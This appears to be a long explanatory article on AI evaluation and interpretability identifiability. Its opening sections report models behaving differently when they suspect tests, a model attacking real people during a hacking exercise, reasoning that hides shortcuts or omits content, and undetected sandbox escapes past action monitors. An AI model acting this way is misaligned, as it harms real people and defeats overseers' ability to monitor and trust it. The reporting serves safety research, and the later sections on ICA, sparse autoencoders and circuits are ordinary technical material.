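How much this affects the value of a test depends on how often the model suspects a test in real use. If it does so in 96 per cent of real conversations too, the suspicion doesn't distinguish tests from real use, and the model cannot use it to behave well only in tests. If it does so in 5 per cent of real conversations, the suspicion separates the two almost perfectly.

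Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that it recognised tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed records of the tests, and a judge model scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked the model's treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of the records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

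The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about the direction or size of the change that recognition made to the model's behaviour. The score does not measure the change either. It links a suspicion to a choice the model made, but the effect of the suspicion is the difference between that choice and the one the model would have made without it. The prevalence of recognition is also uncertain, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

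A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which is the usual worry, or worse, because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In mid-2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

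Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore does not fully explain the attacks. The model may have held that belief only while it was useful for the task, or its written reasoning may have had little to do with its choice to attack.

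Newer models behaved better in tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or a greater awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations fit the test results, but they predict different behaviour in real use.

### When written reasoning stops tracking what a model does

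Most current models write out reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misconduct, so they can observe more than the model's actions. The reasoning's usefulness depends on how closely it matches what the model does, which training can change.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, while those it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

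The number of shortcuts counted in the written reasoning is the number the model takes times the share it mentions. As with the weights a and b, the product can fall because either factor falls. If a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90, a later count of 35 could mean that it now takes 39 and mentions nine tenths of them, or that it still takes 100 and mentions about a third. Google could see that the share mentioned had changed because it had some way to detect shortcuts the model did not mention. A developer with only the written reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

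A model can also rely less on written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's tests do not show how often models leave content out without being told to.

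Monitoring actions alone has limits too. AISI asked models to escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so about 16 per cent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on this work, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

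### What tests can still establish

A failed test is informative even if the model recognised that it was being tested. The nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond its exercise disprove the hypothesis that it never does so, whatever it believed at the time. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

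Tests also give a range for how often a behaviour occurs under the conditions tested. If the 43 runs were independent, the rate of unsanctioned actions in that exercise was probably between 11 and 35 per cent. Santos-Grueiro accepts both points and objects only to treating a result from one regime as true of the model in every regime.

Another reply is that testers can make tests more realistic. Santos-Grueiro proves that the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment is limited by how much information the model's input carries about which of the two it is in. Suppose a cue appears in 60 per cent of tests and 40 per cent of real conversations, and nothing else distinguishes them. A model that misbehaves whenever the cue is absent will misbehave in 60 per cent of real conversations, but also in 40 per cent of tests, where the testers will soon catch it.

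Realistic tests work less well against a cue that is rare but reliable. If 10 per cent of real conversations contain something that no test does, such as a reference to an event after the model's release, a model can misbehave only in those conversations and pass every test. The limit still holds, since the model misbehaves in at most 10 per cent of real conversations, but that rate could be disastrous. The signal also includes everything else the model can observe, such as the subject of the conversation. Tests of dangerous behaviour put models in situations that rarely occur in ordinary use, which makes the signal hard to remove.

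The third reply is that a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The post on Mythos 5.2 calls this "evaluation invariance" and quotes Anthropic's published principles for Claude, under which Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model were invariant, the 96 per cent figure would not be a problem.

Researchers can keep a task the same while adding and removing signs of a test, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If a newer model behaves equally well throughout, that favours better training over awareness of being tested as the explanation for its improvement. The result covers only the signs they varied. Researchers also need comparison cases in which the model does not suspect a test. If a model suspects one 96 per cent of the time, 1,000 test conversations would supply about 40 such cases, which may differ from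 the rest in other ways that affect its behaviour.

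## Recovering variables from activations

A claim that a network represents the language of a text, or the mood of its writer, treats these as variables recoverable from the activations. Statisticians have long studied a similar problem called independent component analysis (ICA). An unknown function mixes several independent latent variables, called sources, and an observer tries to recover them from the mixtures alone. The usual example is two people talking at once into two microphones.

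The problem is solvable if the mixing is linear, meaning each observed quantity is a weighted sum of the sources. Suppose the sources are two dice and the observer sees only their sum and their difference. The observer can rule out the sum and the difference as the sources, because independent variables cannot constrain each other. A sum of 12 always comes with a difference of 0, and a sum of 7 never does. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) proves that perfect data determine non-Gaussian sources up to their order and scale.

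Gaussian sources, which follow a bell curve, are an exception. The sum and difference of two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance are also independent, so nobody could tell from the data which pair is the original. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains that, more generally, any rotation of a set of standard Gaussian sources leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

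### Why nonlinear mixing hides the sources

In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved that assuming the sources are independent is not enough to recover them when the mixing function may be nonlinear. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) credits them with a simple transformation that shows why.

Let s₁ and s₂ be independent sources, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The transformation has three steps:

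1. Replace each source by the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile. For example, 0.84 becomes 1, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.16 becomes −1. Call the results g₁ and g₂.
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which gives t₁ = (g₁ + g₂)/√2 and t₂ = (g₂ − g₁)/√2.
3. Turn t₁ and t₂ back into percentiles, u₁ and u₂.

The rotation does not change the distribution of the Gaussian pair, because the density at each point depends only on its distance from the centre. So u₁ and u₂ are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, but each mixes both sources. When s₁ and s₂ are both 0.84, u₁ is 0.92. If s₂ falls to 0.16 and s₁ stays the same, u₁ falls to 0.50.

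Suppose the data came from s₁ and s₂ through some function f. A second function that undoes the three steps and then applies f produces the same data from u₁ and u₂, so the two explanations are observationally equivalent. Other angles of rotation give infinitely many more equivalent explanations. Non-Gaussian sources no longer help, because the first step can turn any continuous variable into a Gaussian one.

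An older construction by Darmois leads to the same problem. For example, if we observe people's heights and weights, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height, so height could be one of the sources. But the construction also works with height and weight swapped, so weight could be one too. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, since independence alone would let us treat any observed variable as a source.

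More informative data can remove the ambiguity. Suppose g₁ and g₂ are the sources, and the observer knows that the recording has two periods. Both sources have variance 1 in the first period, but the variance of g₁ rises to 4 in the second. The rotated pair t₁ and t₂ is independent in the first period but has a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in the second, so the observer can reject it. Biologists get a similar benefit from varying a drug infusion. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* describes theorems based on such changes and on sources whose past values help to predict their future ones. Even with these theorems, the observer can recover only some function of each source, which is its square in the simplest models with changing variances.

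### Language models with identical outputs

A language model's next-token probabilities provide a different kind of extra information, because there are thousands of them for every text. These probabilities say a lot about the final activations, which researchers call the embedding of the text. If f(x) is the embedding of text x and g(y) is a list of weights for token y, the probability of y is proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens therefore satisfies

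log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose two models have embeddings of the same length d and give the same probabilities for every text. Choose d tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions, and write these differences as the rows of a matrix G. The two models' log ratios are equal, so G·f(x) = G′·f′(x), where the primes mark the second model. This gives

f(x) = G⁻¹·G′·f′(x)

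The matrix G⁻¹·G′ is the same for every text, so the two models' embeddings can differ only by a linear map, even if they depend on the text in a very complicated way.

Roeder and colleagues proved this result in 2021 for models whose embeddings have equal length and whose embeddings and token weights vary enough. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, remove both conditions. Suppose the embeddings contain three numbers, but the differences between token weights are always zero in the third place. The third number then has no effect on any probability. One model could use it to store the square of the text's length, while another model with the same probabilities might not have it. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their embeddings that affect the output, and another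 connects the corresponding parts of their token weights.

They then ask which patterns in one model must also appear in every equivalent model. For example, in some models, the embedding of a text followed by a question such as "Is the text written in English?" is a linear function of the embedding of the text alone, plus a constant. A linear probe on the text's embedding can then reproduce the probabilities the model would give to "yes" and "no" if asked the question. If this pattern lies entirely within the part of the embedding that affects the output, either all equivalent models have it or none do.

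A probe of this kind therefore does not depend on chance features of a single training run. But it identifies how the model would answer a question, which an outsider could learn by asking the model. The theorem gives no similar guarantee for information in the final embedding that does not affect the model's output.

Another famous pattern is that the difference between the weights for "easy" and "easiest" points in the same direction as the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the weights that affects the output, this holds exactly when the log ratio of one pair's probabilities is always a fixed multiple of the other's. Outside that part, an equivalent model may not have the pattern. The words don't have to be related in meaning, so the pattern could also hold for four random strings. Marconato and colleagues suggest that it reflects regularities in the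 text people write.

Angles between embeddings are not identifiable from outputs. The linear map that sends (a, b) to (a + b, b) leaves (1, 0) unchanged and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), so two perpendicular directions end up 45 degrees apart. Two concepts with perpendicular directions in one model could be at almost any angle in another model with the same outputs.

These theorems apply to models whose probabilities match exactly. Two models trained on the same text would match if both learned its distribution perfectly, but Marconato and colleagues point out that perfect learning is impossible if some text has a true probability of zero, because the models give every text a positive probability.

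### From linear mixtures to single variables

A linear map can still mix all the variables together. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when training recovers the variables up to a linear map and when it recovers them individually. In their setting, n latent variables determine an input through an unknown invertible function, and a network with m activations in its last layer learns to predict a label. They assume that the log ratio of the true probabilities of any two labels is linear in the latent variables. The labels depend on n′ independent combinations of these variables, where n′ may be smaller than n.

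If m is at least n′, every network with the lowest possible loss computes a linear function of the latent variables, apart from activity that does not affect its predictions. When n′ equals n, the network's activations reveal the latent variables up to a linear map. When n′ is smaller, they reveal n′ identifiable combinations of the variables but generally not the separate variables.

If m is smaller than n′, the best network usually computes a nonlinear function, and even the linear mixtures can't be recovered. Zhou and Klindt tested this with n′ = 8 and networks with 2 to 10 activations. Nonlinear networks predicted the labels better than linear ones when there were fewer than 8 activations, and both were almost perfect with 8 or more.

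The assumption about labels rules out the twisted variables u₁ and u₂, which independence could not do in nonlinear ICA. If label probabilities have this linear form in s₁ and s₂, they will not have it in u₁ and u₂. But the assumption also determines which variables count as the true ones, and a researcher who doesn't already know the latent variables cannot check it directly. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible network.

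Zhou and Klindt give two sets of further conditions that identify the variables one by one. One requires exactly as many activations as latent variables, no negative values, and a preference for small activations. For example, suppose two independent latent variables are never negative and each have a mean and standard deviation of 1. Let an activation be a·z₁ + b·z₂, with a and b not negative, and fix its variance at 1, so that a² + b² = 1. Its average square is then 1 + (a + b)². This equals 2 if the activation follows a single variable and 3 if it mixes them equally, so the preference for small activations favours one variable per unit. In simulations, the units lined up with single variables, though slowly. The alignment became much worse when Zhou and Klindt allowed the latent variables to be negative.

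The other route requires the latent variables to be sparse, meaning that no more than k of them are nonzero at once. It can recover more variables than there are measurements. Suppose a network keeps only two combinations of three latent variables:

first reading = z₁ + z₃

second reading = z₂ + z₃

If only one variable is ever active, the readings identify it. Readings of (2, 0) mean that z₁ is 2, (0, 2) means that z₂ is 2, and (2, 2) means that z₃ is 2. If two variables can be active together, (2, 2) could also mean that z₁ and z₂ are both 2.

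The condition for a unique answer uses the spark of a matrix, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. In this example the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). No two are multiples of each other, but the third is the sum of the other two, so the spark is 3. A solution with at most k active variables is the only such solution if the spark is greater than 2k, which holds here for k = 1 but not for k = 2. If two different solutions of this kind gave the same readings, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k columns that adds up to zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k.

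Zhou and Klindt prove that a trained network inherits this property from the true relation between latent variables and labels. They present this as an explanation for why sparse autoencoders succeed. However, recovering z this way requires the matrix, which someone with only the activations must also learn. In their simulations, a sparse decoder trained with supervision recovered the latent variables almost perfectly at every level of sparsity. Without supervision, the average correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 when only one variable was active at a time and fell noticeably when more were active.

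### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

An algorithm could find the same variables every time it runs and still not find the ones that generated the data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation statistically identifiable if every perfectly trained copy of a model has the same one, up to a small error and a simple transformation such as a rotation. The representation is structurally identifiable if it also matches the latent variables that generated the data.

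Nelson and colleagues' *statistical* identifiability is closer to what biologists call structural identifiability than to practical identifiability, because it concerns whether unlimited data and perfect training leave only one answer. Here, "structural identifiability" keeps its biological meaning, and Nelson and colleagues' two properties are called consistency across runs and a match to the truth.

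If every run matched the truth, the runs would match each other, so disagreement between runs is evidence that they don't all match the truth. Agreement doesn't prove that they do, because the runs could share an error, just as ten thermometers with the same manufacturing fault can all show the same wrong temperature.

Nelson and colleagues prove a consistency result for layers before the last, which Marconato and colleagues' theorem does not cover. They assume that a network's outputs are consistent and that the layers after a given layer stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The activations at that layer then agree across runs up to rotation, reflection, shifting and an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The square root is 0.14 when L is 0.01 and 0.46 when L is 0.1, so the guarantee weakens quickly as L grows. They acknowledge that L is hard to measure.

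Linear ICA can then remove the rotation, leaving only the order and sign of the variables unknown. Treating the recovered variables as the true ones requires assuming that the process turning latent variables into data also roughly preserves distances. On artificial benchmarks with known latent variables, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA did at least as well as specialised methods. Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to a large model of microscope images of cells. It separated biological differences from differences between laboratory batches, and the model's predictions then generalised better to new data.

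### Sparse autoencoders with different random seeds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Training starts from random numbers that depend on a seed, so a simple consistency check is to retrain the SAE with another seed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) first did this with two SAEs of 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same data in the same order. An algorithm paired each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

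Each SAE feature has one direction for detecting it in the activations and another for adding it to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

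Many of the unshared features still had clear interpretations, even though another run had not found them. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

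The experiment does not show whether the failure is structural. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of SAE training, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Better training might favour a single solution if some were worse than others, but no amount of data or training would help if the best solutions themselves differed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. About 52 per cent of features were "stable", meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were "unstable", meaning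 they reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

The unstable features contributed less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse its predictions became. Removing stable features worsened predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose partly because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader concepts.

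The directions of the unstable features were also less random than the low matching rates suggest. Together, they occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable features did, and the part found in one run closely approximated the part found in another. This would happen if the runs found the same subspace but divided it up differently. For example, one SAE could reconstruct the point (1, 1) from two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another could reconstruct it equally well from a single feature along the diagonal.

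Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in almost every run, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane was identifiable even though the individual features in it were not, just as data from a drug study can determine the product of two rates but not either rate alone.

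This qualifies Paulo and Belrose's result. A feature that fails to reappear in other runs is not necessarily noise, because those runs may have represented the same region differently, and many of the features that matter most do reappear. But the evidence comes from smaller models than Llama 3 8B and mainly from SAEs with far fewer features, and Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller SAEs agree more. The shared subspace in GPT-2 also has an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space, so knowing that a feature lies there does little to narrow down its direction. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their artificial example shows how instability could arise but does not prove that it always arises this way.

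Training for longer reduced the unstable share to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off. The method of enforcing sparsity made a larger difference, as these GPT-2 results show. "Variance explained" measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

| Type of SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total feature activity | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
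| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Only the 32 strongest kept | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Only the 64 strongest kept | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The most consistent SAE gave the least accurate reconstruction, so a researcher cannot choose between these types on consistency alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features were stable across runs, so the consistency in the trained model reflects something the model learned. Automatic methods that describe features in words still gave high scores to many features from the random network, so a plausible description is weaker evidence that a feature was learned than its reappearance in other runs.

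Developers can also increase consistency by adding a preference for certain solutions. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on large weights to SAEs trained on Pythia 70M. The share of features in use that appeared across seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty eliminated most features, reducing the number in use from 16,384 to 1,699 in one comparison, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer features, and say that they did not compare the penalised SAE with one that was small from the start.

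### When sparse autoencoders find the true features

A researcher who knows the true features can check directly whether an SAE would find them. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that activations are weighted sums of true features, and that there are more features than activations. They derive an exact solution for a simple SAE that uses the same weights to detect features and reconstruct activations.

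One example has three true features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but only two activations. The first activation is the strength of feature 1, and the second is the strength of feature 2 minus that of feature 3. The activations are therefore 0.5 and 0.2. The SAE reports feature strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it makes feature 2, the strongest, look weaker than feature 1 and misses feature 3 completely.

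A better SAE could not reliably recover the true strengths from the same two activations, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same numbers. The SAE in this example has the correct feature directions, and only the strengths are wrong. If feature 2 or feature 3 is active on its own, the sign of the second activation shows which. Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE fully recovers the features as they become extremely sparse, so that two are almost never active at once. If the SAE also has exactly as many features as there are true ones, this solution is unique apart from their order.

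Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features to be active at once and ask only whether their directions are identifiable. They require each activation vector to contain a small, bounded number of features with positive strengths, and each feature to be reasonably strong when present. The feature directions must be nearly perpendicular, and no two features may appear together too often. Under these conditions the directions are identifiable up to order, scale, a small error and splitting, in which a larger set may replace one feature, such as "dog", with several narrower ones, such as different breeds.

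The limit on how often features appear together is strict. When one feature appears, any particular other feature must appear with it well under 1/√n of the time, where n is the number of true features. In simulations with 256 features, the share of features that Chen and colleagues' SAE recovered fell sharply near the threshold of about 6 per cent. With 10,000 features, the threshold would be 1 per cent, and many pairs of concepts in ordinary text probably appear together more often than that. If a model had separate features for doctors and hospitals, for example, they would often be active together.

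Chen and colleagues also designed a training method and proved that a simplified version of it recovers all the features under similar conditions. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the full method was more consistent across seeds than keeping only the strongest features, but an SAE with a penalty on total feature activity was even more consistent in three of four comparisons. The true features of this model are unknown, so the experiment could not test whether any method recovered them.

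Both theorems assume that true features exist and add up linearly. Zhou and Klindt also assume that the data have sparse causes. They say that whether a true process of this kind exists is perhaps a philosophical question that no data or theory will settle. Researchers can test a feature by changing it and watching what the model does, but some other feature might have had the same effect.

### Different steering vectors with similar effects

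Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask whether a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations, can be identified from its effect on the output. For a small enough change, that effect is approximately J·v, where v is the steering vector and J is a matrix of the output's sensitivities to the activations. If J maps some nonzero vector v₀ to zero, then adding any small multiple of v₀ to v leaves the effect approximately unchanged. In that case, infinitely many vectors have approximately the same effect, so a vector's effect cannot show that it is the model's only direction for honesty or politeness.

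They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and took the average difference in activations as the steering vector. They then added random perpendicular vectors to it and used classifiers to score how strongly the model's text showed the trait. Average scores with and without the added vectors differed by about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, which is negligible by convention.

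They also compared each steering vector with a second one, the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. The trait scores still differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in all ten cases.

The similarity of −0.54 was for sentiment in Llama. If the first vector made the text more positive, a vector pointing partly the other way should have made it less positive unless its other components compensated. The similar scores could mean that those components did compensate, or that neither vector changed sentiment much at the strength tested. Equivalence was also weaker in some conditions. In one of the prompt sets Venkatesh and Kurapath tested, the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness differed by about 0.7 standard deviations. They attribute this to more variable classifier scores,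 but measuring the difference in standard deviations already accounts for that variation.

A more direct test compared the scores the model assigns to each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved these scores 54 to 105 per cent as far as steering had. The altered vectors therefore affected the output differently, even though the trait classifiers gave similar results.

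Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector changed the output less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length. But geometry explains most of this gap. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the original, so the replacement shifts the steering vector about 1.41 times as far as adding a perpendicular vector does. Even if every direction affected the output equally, adding a perpendicular vector would have about 0.71 times the effect of the replacement. The measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen, consistent with this calculation, and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama.

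The experiments also do not establish how many directions J maps to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated this from how activations varied over 200 prompts, and acknowledge that they did not check whether directions with little variation also have little effect on the output. If each prompt supplied one list of activations, the 200 lists could vary in at most 199 directions, regardless of how many of Llama's 4,096 dimensions affect its output.

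A narrower version of their conclusion still holds. A trait score is a single number, while a steering vector for Llama has 4,096 components. If the score responds linearly to small changes in the activations, it depends only on the vector's component along one direction, and the vector can vary in the other 4,095 dimensions without affecting the score. To find out which of two vectors is closer to the model's own direction for a trait, a researcher therefore needs observations on which the vectors differ. The next-token scores differed in every comparison, so anyone who can run the model can obtain such observations.

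## Whether a circuit or algorithm can be uniquely recovered

Researchers can find the variables inside a network without knowing how the network uses them. For example, a model may have one direction for the ones digit of a sum and another for the tens digit, and combine them by any of several methods. To identify the method, researchers look for an algorithm whose steps correspond to parts of the network's computation.

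Méloux and colleagues divide this work into two strategies. Some researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a given behaviour by itself, and then work out what its components compute. Others begin with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for its variables. Each strategy has its own tests, and the question of identifiability is whether only one explanation can score perfectly on them.

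### Finding a circuit and interpreting it

Researchers test a candidate circuit by switching off the rest of the network and running the circuit alone. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's, so a perfect circuit has an error of zero.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of a network with several perfect circuits. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we switch off B, the output still equals X, so A alone is a perfect circuit. B alone is also a perfect circuit, as are A and B together. A preference for small circuits rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. Swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so no general preference for simplicity can break the tie.

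Intervening on single units shows which circuit is correct in this example. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the full network outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both units. Here we knew in advance that there were two pathways and which units to set. In a large network nobody knows this in advance, and one pathway may back up another on only some inputs.

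Interpreting a circuit adds a second source of ambiguity. Consider an XOR network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, u and v, and an output y:

u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

v = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

y = 3u − 2v

| Inputs on | u | v | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

We could say that u detects whether at least one input is on (OR), counting both 1 and 2 as a "yes", and that v detects whether both are on (AND), counting only 3. The output is then "OR but not AND", which is XOR. But we could also say that u detects AND, counting only 2 as a "yes", and that v detects OR, counting 1 and 3. Both interpretations fit every activation on every input, so we can't determine which is right by watching the network run.

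### An interchange intervention step by step

An interchange intervention can tell them apart. We run the network on one input, called the base, and replace an internal value with the value it has on another input, called the source. We then make the matching replacement in the algorithm and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Suppose the base has one input on and the source has both on. On the base, u and v are both 1 and the output is 1. Replacing v with its source value of 3 gives y = 3 − 6 = −3, which counts as "no" because it is below 0.5. If v stands for AND, the intervention changes AND from "no" to "yes" and leaves OR at "yes", so the algorithm also predicts "no". If v stands for OR, which is "yes" on both the base and the source, the intervention should change nothing, so the algorithm wrongly predicts "yes".

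We can replace either unit for each of the 16 pairs of base and source inputs, which makes 32 interventions. The interpretation with u as OR and v as AND predicts all 32 outputs, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent. The reversed interpretation predicts 12, so its accuracy is 37.5 per cent.

Interventions can also distinguish algorithms that agree on every ordinary input. "OR but not AND" and "OR differs from AND" give the same answers on these inputs because AND is never true when OR is false. An intervention can make AND true while OR is false. If neither input is on and we replace v with 3, the output is −6, a "no". "OR but not AND" predicts this result, while "OR differs from AND" predicts "yes".

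When an algorithm and a network respond alike to all matching interventions, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Because they rarely expect each of the algorithm's variables to occupy a single unit, they use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They replace one coordinate, convert the result back into activations and let the network continue. In a common method, distributed alignment search, a program adjusts the map until the network's outputs under intervention match the algorithm's. A perfect score therefore means that the search succeeded. It is evidence about the network only if the search would have failed for a wrong algorithm.

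### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies on networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, they found 85 perfect circuits. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500. They then tested only two candidate algorithms by hand. After removing redundant mappings, they found 159 ways to locate an algorithm's variables in the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. Both algorithms had such mappings. Interchange interventions picked out one reading of u and v in the earlier example, but in this larger network they did not determine either the algorithm or its location.

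The totals depend on how explanations are counted. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Circuits that differ by one dispensable connection therefore count separately, and many of the 85 may be minor variations on each other. But the search for interpretations allowed only one unit per logic gate and ignored trivial relabelling, so it missed some possibilities. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are stronger evidence against unique recovery than the size of the totals.

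The researchers next trained many networks on different logic gates, with two hidden layers of two to five units each. As the layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30 per cent of the network.

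Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change after that. The researchers had expected a network with more tasks to use its activations more efficiently, leaving less spare capacity for alternative explanations. Language models perform many tasks, so their size alone is a poor guide to how ambiguous their circuits are.

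Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks trained on toy tasks differ drastically from language models, and that the problem may not occur in them. They argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at larger scales has to show that it does. They also tested a larger network, with 265 hidden units, that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They searched its last few layers and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Each of these can be attached to all the earlier layers, so the full network has at least that many. But the layers they searched had only three units each, as in the XOR network. The experiment therefore shows that attaching a toy network to a larger one doesn't remove the toy network's ambiguity, but it provides little evidence about ambiguity in large layers.

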